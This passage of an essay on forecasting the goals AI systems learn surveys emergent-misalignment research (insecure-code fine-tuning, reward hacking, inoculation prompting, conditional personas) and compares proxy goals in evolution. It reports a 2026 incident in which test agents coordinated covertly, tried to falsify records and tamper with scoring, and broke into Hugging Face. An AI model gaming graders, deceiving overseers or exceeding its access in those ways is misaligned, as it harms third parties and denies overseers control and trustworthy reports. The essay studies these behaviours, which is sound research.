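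The invented figures are far too high, but they reproduce the pattern in the table, where mixing left much more conditional misalignment than later benign training did. They also show that to remove the cue's effect, the developer would need distinguishing situations, which here means good answers to prompts that contain the cue.

A developer who does not know about the bad examples would struggle to choose those prompts. Dubiński and colleagues could guess that fish might act as a cue because they had written the recipes. The overall rate of conditional misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. This pattern held when the researchers trained six models at each of the key shares, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The toy version would not have predicted it.

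### Rewarding hacks and permitting them

Emergent misalignment can also result from a flawed reward, without anyone supplying bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, taught models about certain reward hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the models on extra documents about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where the hacks earned reward. The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the coding tasks.

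After the insecure-code result, a forecaster could have guessed that a model rewarded for cheating might misbehave elsewhere, but it would have been harder to guess where. Dubiński and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid's team followed the reinforcement learning with ordinary safety training on conversations. This eliminated the misbehaviour in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

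MacDiarmid's team also told the model during training that hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. Hacks still earned reward, but misalignment in other tests fell by 75 to 90%. The team thinks that pretraining had taught the model to associate cheating with bad intentions, and that permission breaks this association because the model is then acting within its instructions.

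This result is useful to a forecaster because it means that what a model learns depends on the accompanying prompt, which the developer controls, as well as on the reward and the rewarded behaviour.

However, inoculation can turn the inoculating prompt into a cue for misaligned answers, as Dubiński and colleagues found when they used it in supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training on written reasoning also helped. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.1% with the reasoning included and 18.4% in a similar experiment without it. Anthropic's models learned from their own outputs and reasoned before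 answering, which may be why inoculation worked better for them.

It is also unclear how often learning to hack leads to other misconduct. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most runs. Their wider misalignment was inconsistent. One version of the smallest model, Olmo-7B, averaged 12.8% across six misalignment tests, but most of that came from one test of whether it would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time. Its rate on each of the other five was at most 5.5%.

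Two of the four models also became more misaligned after training on documents about reward hacking, before any reinforcement learning. This had not happened in Anthropic's experiments. In another set-up, which combined the documents with the prompts, the largest model became less misaligned. The effect of giving a model permission to hack was also uncertain. A reader pointed out that average misalignment was highest when the prompt included a request to hack, apparently the opposite of what Anthropic had found. Golechha and colleagues replied that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

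Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested two models that had learned to hack rewards. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. But in other tests, both were more deceptive than similar models that had not learned to hack, and one was also more willing to sabotage oversight. Whether a forecast that "reward hacking will cause misalignment" was correct would depend on the test used. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore proposes measuring eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and comparing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

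### Learning to hack from correct answers

Not rewarding hacks may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner asked a model to solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged hacking, and discarded every solution that hacked. They then trained the model on the remaining honest solutions, without the encouraging prompt. The model became more likely to hack, even on test problems of the same kind as the training problems.

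The reasoning that came before the honest solutions seems to be responsible for this. The researchers found that the model mentioned a test case in 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. The model therefore practised thinking about how to satisfy the tests, although every final answer was correct. Before this training, it may have had a strong habit of giving honest answers but much weaker habits in how it reasoned. If so, training would have changed its reasoning more than its answers at first, until the reasoning began to change the answers too.

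The result fits shard theory's prediction that a model's reasoning during training can shape its motives even when its answers stay the same. But the experiment used supervised training on a small dataset, so it does not show how large the effect would be in a long reinforcement learning run, where training would correct a hack that lowered the reward.

The same mechanism can also help developers. Azarbal and others later generated answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model to give those answers under prompts that tolerated it. The model learned to behave well even when its instructions allowed misbehaviour.

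### Characters learned in pretraining

Several of these results make sense if fine-tuning mostly changes which character a model plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining because it must predict text by and about many sorts of people. Later training picks one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, a forecaster should ask what sort of character would have produced the training data.

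Bayes' rule gives a simple way to make this precise. If $c$ is a character and the training data consist of responses $y_i$ to prompts $x_i$, then

$$P(c\mid \text{data})\propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,c).$$

Suppose there are only two characters, and a helpful one starts out 1,000 times as probable as a malicious one. The helpful character writes insecure code unasked 10% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by five, so after five programs it is about three times as probable as the helpful one. If the user had asked for insecure code for a class, both characters might have supplied it 90% of the time, and no number of examples would favour either one.

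This explains why a good reason or explicit permission can matter so much when the response stays the same. It also predicts that harmless data could produce a harmful character. Betley and colleagues tested this in their work on "weird generalisation". They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in which the assistant answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, for instance by naming Wagner as its favourite composer. Many people would name Wagner, but hardly anyone except Hitler would give all 90 answers. Those 90 questions also asked for an unusual format. After training, the model took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned when prompted to use that format. Without it, the model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally.

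The format also shows a limit of the hypothesis, because no ordinary character is Hitler when answers need special tags and a helpful assistant otherwise. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn "conditional personas", and their fish recipes suggest the same. Adding conditional personas to the hypothesis fits the evidence but makes it much less useful for prediction. If a character can depend on any feature of the prompt, a forecaster also needs to know which features a model will use, and the hypothesis does not specify them.

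Those features can be strange. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an inoculating prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The inoculation worked in nine of ten runs when the test didn't include the prompt. When it did, those nine models said they were Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led models to claim to be Hitler, although it means the opposite. So did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, depending on the random seed. When the researchers inoculated models with a different prompt, only prompts very close to it had this effect.

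A model that had only inferred a character from the data should not treat an instruction and its opposite alike, so the model seems to have learned something about the wording as well. The influence of response length in *An Emergent Mirage* also looks more like a superficial correlation than an inference about character. The aesthetic preferences are harder to judge. A defender of the hypothesis could say that odd tastes suggest an odd character, but this would be more convincing if someone had predicted them before the experiment.

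Dubiński and colleagues predict that inoculation will work less well when pretraining associates a behaviour more strongly with bad character. In their experiments, the inoculating prompt or a similar one brought back the trained Hitler persona nearly 100% of the time. Such prompts produced misaligned answers up to 31% of the time in models trained on insecure code and 11.6% in models trained on wrong trivia answers. This order matches the prediction, but they made the prediction after seeing these results. The experiments also differed in their measures and in who wrote the training answers. A fair test would rank new behaviours by how strongly pretraining associates them with bad character before training the models.

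Evidence is mixed on whether emergent misalignment can be detected from a model's internal activity. The OpenAI researchers found a feature associated with a "toxic persona" that became more active in a GPT-4o model trained to hack, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in the main test. Measuring such features could give developers an early warning. But *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

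Marks and colleagues leave open whether everything a model does comes from its character or the model could also have goals outside that character. This matters more as reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of training. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* contrasted it with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which large amounts of reinforcement learning distort the existing character instead of switching to another one. If *AI 2027* is right about this, knowing the characters in the pretraining data would be a good guide to a lightly trained model but a poorer one to a heavily trained agent.

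### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of their behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

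The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything.

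An agent that only wanted the flag could have stopped there, but these agents kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained the flag. They tried to build easier versions of their targets, falsify their records and tamper with the scoring. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find material that would reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues judged that this mattered more to the agents than finding real solutions. OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to defeat, and they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

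This is strong evidence that the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer as they imagined it. An impossible task is an unusually clear distinguishing situation because an agent cannot solve it but may still be able to pass. The agents' precautions also matched what they thought the scorer could see. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned about the record of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning.

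The agents' choices fit several more specific motives, and none of them fits everything.

| Possible motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A high score for itself | One agent removed its own experiment because it might spoil its score | Some agents ran experiments whose results only others could use |
| High scores for all the agents | Agents near the end of their runs set up scripts to send the others information about the scorer | Many volunteers thought they had already lost their own chance, so helping cost them little |
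| Completing the assigned task | Early messages were mostly about valid solutions | Agents later tried to fake success at tasks they believed impossible |
| Cooperating with other agents | One agent reasoned that it should "obey collective" | Some agents hesitated and gave in only under pressure |

Other agents urged an agent with a large remaining budget to end its run early for the sake of an experiment. It reasoned that its own utility might already be near zero, so the sacrifice was rational. This suggests an agent that puts its own score before the group's, but an agent that tends to go along with its peers might produce the same reasoning. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents. A reader of a post by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying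 very hard to complete the task and found that communicating and influencing the evaluator helped. In the behavioural selection model's terms, either a fitness-seeker or a kludge of habits for getting past graders could have done most of what the agents did.

A developer could have predicted some of this from the agents' earlier behaviour, without knowing their motives. The attack was on a new scale, but it was made possible by agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which OpenAI has said began in training in May. In late June, one agent gained administrator access to the package store. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July and allowed tests to restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again.

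Tracing the motives back to training is much harder. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and the same model had taken part in the attack.

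The best way to separate the possible motives would be to test the same model in new situations. An experimenter could tell it that nobody will score its work, or offer it a way to help other agents that would definitely prevent it from scoring well itself. But OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident, and neither the investigators nor OpenAI's researchers could query it.

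## What evolution shows about the choice of proxies

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had plenty of behaviour to study but knew little about the motives behind it. We know much more about human motives. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but people want food, sex, status and company, and hardly anyone tries to maximise copies of their genes. Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that fertility fell as incomes rose in modern times, so people readily gave up expected offspring for other things. If we treat natural selection as the base optimiser and genetic fitness as the base objective, human desires look like proxy goals.

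Pessimists about learned goals cite human evolution as a case in which strong selection for one thing produced agents that care about other things. Optimists can cite it too, because the proxies are not arbitrary. Food and sex helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and nearly everyone wants them. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) makes a point both sides can accept, that several rules of behaviour may do well in the environment where they evolved and then perform differently in a new one.

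A forecaster wants to know whether someone familiar with the ancestral environment could have predicted which proxies selection would favour. Economists have built models that try to make this prediction.

### Why offspring are a poor guide to action

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an individual with one acts to make that number as high as possible on average. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) models an individual who chooses repeatedly between two unknown gambles, such as two places to look for food. Each gamble yields some rate of consumption, which determines the average rate at which the individual produces offspring.

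The model assumes that the link between consumption and offspring has been stable long enough for selection to act on it. The gambles are new to each individual, who can try them many times. Robson shows that an individual whose utility function values consumption according to the offspring it tends to produce can do as well as possible with a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does this well for every possible pair of gambles must lead individuals to choose as though they had that utility function.

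In a survey, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), Robson argues that individuals have too few offspring to learn which choices produce the most by counting them. Robson and Robalino (2025) illustrate this in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An individual who tries each option once, picks whichever did better and breaks ties at random will settle on B, the worse option, a third of the time.

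An individual with an inborn preference for A never makes this mistake. Those with the preference average 5/3 offspring, and those who experiment average 14/9 once they have settled. This advantage of about 7% per generation would double the first group's numbers relative to the second's after ten generations. In effect, the inborn preference lets an individual rely on the experience of many ancestors instead of its own.

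Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue, which could not look ahead to the end of most games. It instead scored positions by features such as which pieces were left, which served as a proxy for winning just as food is a proxy for offspring. Those scores could come from statistics on many complete games.

This account predicts that selection supplies values for things whose effect on fitness stays the same, such as food, while individuals learn things that change from place to place, such as where the food is. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson overlooks relevant work in evolutionary theory. He draws on ideas such as specialised mental modules and quick heuristics to give a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. If he is right, a forecaster might still be able to say which things people respond to,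 but should be less confident that one consistent utility function underlies their responses.

### Cues whose causes an individual cannot work out

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask when selection favours valuing an action in addition to its result. In their model, an individual either accepts or rejects an option, such as eating some food. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and its probability is $p$ if the individual accepts and $q$ if it rejects. The individual estimates $p$ and $q$ from a noisy signal of each.

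Their crucial assumption is that the individual must interpret every signal by the same rule, however reliable the signal is. They argue that random mutation can easily make a food taste better but can hardly create an understanding of what the food does. They note that a description of basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

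Let success be worth 1 to the individual and the act of accepting be worth $y$. If $\delta$ is the individual's estimate of $p-q$, the individual accepts whenever $y+\delta>0$. Samuelson and Swinkels also assume that the true difference, $\Delta=p-q$, does not fall on average as the estimate rises. Their central result is that the best value of $y$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid\delta=-y]=0.$$

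The individual should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. If the individual judges these borderline cases correctly, valuing only success ($y=0$) is best. Otherwise, selection favours giving the action some value of its own.

In one of their examples, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the individual sees it perfectly. Rejecting always has a 1/3 chance of success, but the signal about rejecting is noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the two options look equally good, accepting is in fact better by 1/6 on average. The best value of $y$ is 1/3.

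With $y=0$ the individual succeeds 50% of the time, and with $y=1/3$ about 52.5%. An individual who knew both probabilities would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so valuing the act for its own sake recovers a little under half of the success rate lost to bad information.

Under the model, we can't reliably predict how strongly an animal will desire something from how much it contributes to fitness. Even a vital action need not be desired for its own sake, as long as the individual understands what it leads to. For example, an animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to enjoy courtship.

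The individual's average error is also a poor guide to what selection favours, because only errors in borderline cases change the individual's choices. Suppose that when an individual estimates the advantage of accepting an option at $\delta$, the true advantage is $0.1+0.5\delta$ on average. An individual whose typical estimate is 0.6 usually overrates the option, since the true advantage then averages 0.4. But selection still favours adding 0.2 to the option's appeal, because the option breaks even at an estimate of −0.2. If the estimates were less informative, say with 0.1 in place of 0.5, the best addition would rise from 0.2 to 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can hardly stop ourselves from blinking, since we rarely have good evidence that not blinking would be wise.

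The best value can also depend on the situation. A hunter may know the current dangers of a hunt but have a poor sense of how likely a famine is. Selection should then favour hunters who rely heavily on their own judgement when deciding whether to hunt, and less on it when deciding whether to eat a steak that is already there. Raising the appeal of steak everywhere would encourage too much risky hunting. A better solution is to make it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten. If the best added value is 0.1 for the hunt and 0.3 for the steak at hand, selection can achieve both by making eating worth 0.1 and leaving a visible steak uneaten worth −0.2.

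This explains why people put the cashews away before dinner, and it means that efficient selection can produce desires that vary with context. The mouse that sought cheese more readily near the corner of its maze also learned a preference that varied with context, although nobody has shown that it learned it for the same reason.

Rayo and Robson reach a related result in a model where the individual doesn't have to misjudge anything. Selection has in effect gathered some information $s$ about the best action, and the individual observes local information $t$. In their simplest example, the best utility function is

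$$U=\text{offspring}-\frac{v_t}{v_s}(x-s)^2,$$

where $x$ is the action and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the variances of the errors in the two kinds of information. If ancestral experience is four times as precise as the individual's own, the penalty for departing from it has a weight of 4. If it is a quarter as precise, the weight is 0.25.

They illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers pose more danger overall. A hiker has few good reasons to approach a polar bear, whatever the local circumstances, but many good reasons to cross a river. Selection can therefore favour a strong fear of bears and leave rivers to the hiker's judgement.

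In both models, individuals keep some direct interest in success or offspring alongside the proxies. Both models also imply that the proxies should matter less when individuals understand their situation better. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an individual who fully understood the causes and probabilities involved would do strictly better by valuing only descendants than by valuing anything else as well.

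### Searching for the best reward

The economic models derive the best utility function for an individual who makes good use of it. Real animals also have to learn how to act, and a reward that is easy to learn from may be better than one that describes fitness exactly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this by simulating the whole process. For an agent $A$ that learns by reinforcement, they define the optimal reward function as

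$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{A,E,r})\big],$$

where $E$ is an environment drawn at random, $h$ is the history of the agent's life in it when it learns from the reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. The agent never sees $F$ and learns only from $r$.

In their experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 by 6 grid with barriers. One corner had food and another had water, and the corners changed from one life to the next. Eating removed hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

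The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a fixed reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| State | Reward per step | Fitness per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 | 0 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 | 1 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent with this reward dislikes thirst for its own sake, so the search had found a proxy. Many reward functions beat the best one based on hunger alone, and all of them penalised thirst while the agent was hungry.

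Fitness also depended on the size of the penalty. It peaked when thirst reduced the hungry agent's reward by an extra 0.04 per step, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties produced higher fitness than rewarding the agent for food alone. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so at the best setting it prevents about 0.4 in penalties, a little less than the agent gains from one step without hunger. The agent therefore has a reason to drink before it has learned that drinking makes eating possible, but not enough of a reason to stay by the water. With some of the other rewards, agents avoided thirst far more successfully but had low fitness.

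The best reward depends on the learner's limits. Singh and colleagues note that their learning rule would eventually find the best behaviour for any given reward if it had unlimited experience. With that much experience, a reward for food alone should have taught the agent to drink as well, so the thirst penalty seems to have helped because the agent learned slowly and had a finite life. If so, a longer life or faster learning should reduce the proxy's advantage, although it remained after 75,000 steps.

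A reward function that gave zero for hunger and a positive amount for its absence did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this was due to another detail of the learner, which started with estimates close to zero for every action. If familiar actions bring small negative rewards, untried ones look better by comparison and the agent explores. Without negative rewards, it has less reason to explore. A forecaster who knew everything about the food and water but not how the agent learned would have missed this.

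A later paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, applies the same idea to curiosity. It concludes that selection probably made exploration rewarding in itself because exploring had contributed to reproductive success. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn its benefits, and animals keep exploring even when it stops leading to anything else. This is evidence against an older explanation from psychology, that animals learn to explore because it has led to food or safety.

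### How far the comparison with machine learning goes

One difference between evolution and gradient descent is how much information each can pass to the learner. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that evolution had to specify the brain through DNA, and that our ancestors could not have learned that DNA existed from anything they could see. To care about genetic fitness as such, people would have needed an inborn concept of genes. Gradient descent doesn't face this bottleneck, because it adjusts every weight in a network directly. A pretrained language model, unlike our ancestors, may also already have a concept of the intended goal.

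The same difference weakens Samuelson and Swinkels's central assumption that selection can change what an individual likes much more easily than what it believes. Gradient descent changes both through the same weights. If a network underrates some option, training can correct the estimate instead of compensating with a liking for that option. Either change might earn the same reward, so we can't use their model to predict which one a network will learn.

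Robson's small-sample problem is also less serious when a developer can run millions of short episodes and reward each one. The problem returns for tasks whose real outcome takes months to appear, such as writing software that is easy to maintain. A developer might then reward an earlier sign of success, much as selection favoured a taste for food. Unlike evolution, the developer writes this proxy into the reward and can inspect it there.

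Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, thinks that learning during a human life is a better comparison than evolution. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, he said that the genome specifies the brain's structure at birth but stores little information about behaviour there, apart from some circuits that it specifies exactly. In his view, people learn most of what they know by predicting what they will sense next, and a smaller amount of reinforcement learning steers this knowledge. He sees a close parallel in the training of language models.

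If this is right, gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and evolution corresponds more closely to a developer's choice of architecture and reward. The fact that people don't pursue genetic fitness then shows that an outer search can produce a reward that differs from the search's own criterion, as happened in the simulation with food and water. It doesn't show what a network will learn from the reward it gets.

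I think this is a strong objection to treating evolution as one observed run of something like gradient descent, but part of the analogy still holds. In Pope's comparison, too, the learned goals differ from the training signal, since people mostly value things like friends and good meals instead of activity in their reward circuits. The comparison is more encouraging than evolution because those goals are at least close to what the reward circuits responded to. It also gives a forecaster far more cases to study, since billions of people have learned values under broadly similar reward circuits.

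A defender of the evolutionary analogy can also reply that the genome influences more than Pope's emphasis on learning might suggest. Rayo and Robson describe experiments on monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes or flowers. Monkeys readily learn to fear snakes when they see another monkey react fearfully to one, but teaching them to fear flowers in the same way is much harder. The fear comes from learning, but the genome affects which fears are easy to learn. In machine learning terms, that is an inductive bias. On this reading, evolution gives evidence about how an initial bias and later experience combine, and neither alone is enough to predict the result.

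Pope says that deep learning is "very, very difficult to reason about via analogy". He does not consider human learning an exception, because he thinks the brain is doing a form of deep learning. But his comparison with human learning has to hold in detail before it can support a forecast. Human rewards arrive throughout life, whereas a language model usually receives most of its reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict text. Pope noted that mixing feedback about human preferences into pretraining would make the two more similar.

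A developer can create a situation in which a proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, examine the network afterwards and train it again. Natural selection could not detect that people liked sweetness instead of calories, then introduce a sweet food with no calories and penalise eating it. The developer's methods have the limits described earlier, but selection's failure to remove a proxy is still only weak evidence that a developer looking for that proxy would fail too.

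The difference in understanding between evolved individuals and AI systems may be less reassuring. In the economic models, proxies are useful because individuals cannot work out what leads to success. A capable language model may be able to work out what its graders reward, so the same reasoning suggests that selection for reward would favour valuing reward itself rather than crude cues. A developer who hoped to avoid proxies by training a better-informed system might get a system that pursues its grade.

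### What a forecaster could have predicted

A forecaster who knew how our ancestors lived, but not what they wanted, could use the models to guess their wants. The likely candidates are things that had a stable link to reproduction and that individuals could detect, but could not safely or quickly learn to value from their own experience. The table applies these criteria to four cases.

| Candidate | Stable link to fitness | Can individuals learn its value in time? | Forecast |
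|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie-rich food | Yes | No, because a famine may come after generations of plenty | A strong taste for it |
| Large predators | Yes | Only at great risk | Fear, or a readiness to learn it |
| A particular hunting ground | No, because herds move | Yes | A learned preference |
| Courtship | Yes | Yes, if sex is already rewarding | Little appeal of its own |

The first forecast is clearly right, but it would be stronger evidence if someone had made it without knowing the answer. Economists built these models to explain tastes they already knew people had, and a flexible enough theory can explain almost any taste afterwards. A better test would be to take a species whose preferences nobody has studied, predict them from its diet and the dangers it faces, and only then observe what it chooses.

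The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* give our taste for sweet and fatty foods as a standard example of a mismatch between ancestral and modern conditions. A forecaster who knew about this taste could have predicted that if people learned to make food sweeter and fattier than anything in nature, many would eat it even when it harmed them. The forecaster could not have predicted a particular brand of ice cream, because that would have required predicting refrigeration, dairy farming and advertising, which don't follow from facts about ancestral diets.

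Contraception fits the same pattern. Someone who knew that early humans wanted sex more consistently than they wanted children could have predicted that many would have sex without having children once that was possible. This consequence matters most for fitness, and it was easier to foresee than the pill, which nobody studying early humans could have described. A forecaster could also have tested for the sweetness proxy without predicting any modern product, by offering people a sweet food with no calories and a bland one with many.

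Predicting the strength of a proxy is harder than predicting its direction. In the simulation with food and water, anyone who knew the rules could have guessed that a useful reward might penalise thirst. But Singh and colleagues found the best penalty, 0.04, only by trying thousands of rewards, and a penalty that was much too large would have kept the agent at the water. Predicting how far people would go for sweet food when it conflicts with their health would have required detailed knowledge of how they learn and what else they want.

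## The argument that learned goals are too unpredictable

A forecaster who can predict that people will like sweetness has learned something, even without knowing how strong the taste will be or which foods people will invent to satisfy it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think this kind of knowledge will not be enough for advanced AI. The website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely a mixture of many such things. The website gives "Who knows!" as the answer to what the AI would pursue if it became much smarter.

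Yudkowsky gives more of the reasoning in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, and Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), adds to it. We can reconstruct their case as five premises:

1. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training.
2. Which of them a system learns depends on details that nobody can compute in advance.
3. A more capable system has options it lacked in training, and some of these separate the proxy from the intended goal.
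4. A more capable system also reflects on its goals, which can change them.
5. The first serious error with a sufficiently powerful system may be irreversible.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers cannot count on a powerful system to pursue what its training seemed to teach. Both think more knowledge could change this. Yudkowsky believes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Soares expects the problem to be about as hard as mastering other scientific fields. But they doubt that anyone will have the necessary knowledge in time.

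Two of the argument's points concern the content of goals, namely that many goals fit the training and that it is hard to compute which one a system learns. The points about new options and reflection concern stability, meaning whether the good behaviour seen in training, or the goal behind it, lasts as the system becomes more capable. Irreversibility concerns only how serious a mistake would be.

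A forecaster needs to predict both which goal a system learns and whether it keeps that goal as it becomes more capable. If a forecaster correctly names a system's goal at the end of training 90% of the time, and half of those systems keep their goal as they become more capable, the forecast will be right about the more capable system only about 45% of the time. The maze experiments provide evidence almost entirely about how well we can predict the goal at the end of training.

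### Goals that fit and goals that training finds

Many goals fit the same training, but training may hardly ever produce most of them. A commenter made this point in reply to the barn example, in the discussion below *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on the AI Optimists blog. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of levels was enough to make agents mostly seek it. An enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agents did not learn them, presumably because those rules were more complicated than "get the coin".

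Another participant answered that unwanted goals still vastly outweigh wanted ones, even after we weight each goal by how readily a network would learn it. The commenter asked why this didn't also rule out the things deep learning does well. For example, language models that learned to follow instructions from English examples can follow them in other languages. That is a good reply to the claim that training never teaches what developers want, but it doesn't show that training will also give powerful agents the goals developers want. Even in small mazes, some proxies persisted until 10% of levels penalised them.

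CoinRun agents also did not know that they were in training. Steven Byrnes argued in the same discussion that if a system does know this, every goal fits the training data, because the system can scheme by giving the right answers until training ends. He also accepted that if such scheming were impossible, counting goals would give negligible evidence for doom. The strength of the first premise therefore depends on whether a system acquires its goals before or after it understands its training, which researchers might be able to predict.

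### Details that nobody can compute

According to Yudkowsky, training corrects a network's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail. But if the network has a goal that works in training and would be disastrous elsewhere, nothing in training reveals the problem. He adds that developers have no general method for putting a chosen property inside a network or for checking that it is there.

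However, people can often predict an outcome without computing the details that produce it. A pump's gauge shows the pressure in a tyre even though nobody can follow every molecule inside. Similarly, Brown and Young's simple model predicted most of their agents' preferences without tracking what happened inside the networks. Chance differences between training runs limit such forecasts, but researchers could still predict how often each outcome occurs. This reply is weaker for large language models. Brown and Young could train hundreds of similar agents, whereas researchers discovered the effect of training large language models on insecure code by accident.

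Yudkowsky makes some forecasts of his own in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learned perfectly from their ratings would learn the errors too. He is predicting a family of proxies, whatever raters would score highly, which agrees with what Friedl and colleagues proved about the engineer's mistaken labels. He also expects the first solutions that training reaches to score fairly well without having the intended goal internally. Turner rejects this claim about inductive bias as part of a broader argument that dividing alignment into inner and outer parts turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones.

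The second premise is therefore plausible if it means nobody can predict the exact goal a particular system will learn. If it means nobody can say anything about which goals training favours, it conflicts with Yudkowsky's own predictions.

### Unpredictable goals and predictable harm

Yudkowsky and Soares think we cannot know what a powerful AI will want, but they are confident the result would be terrible. Both claims can be true, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket can be almost certain of losing without knowing which number will win.

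The comparison works because every ticket has the same chance. In general, if $A$ is the set of goals that would leave people alive and $T$ is the training parameters, then

$$P(\text{acceptable}\mid T)=\sum_{g\in A}P(g\mid T).$$

Suppose there are a million possible goals and ten are acceptable. If all are equally likely, the chance of an acceptable goal is 1 in 100,000. But if training gives one of those ten a probability of 50%, the chance is at least 50%, even though the number of bad goals has not changed. A forecaster who knows nothing about the probabilities therefore cannot be confident that the outcome will be bad, or that it will be acceptable.

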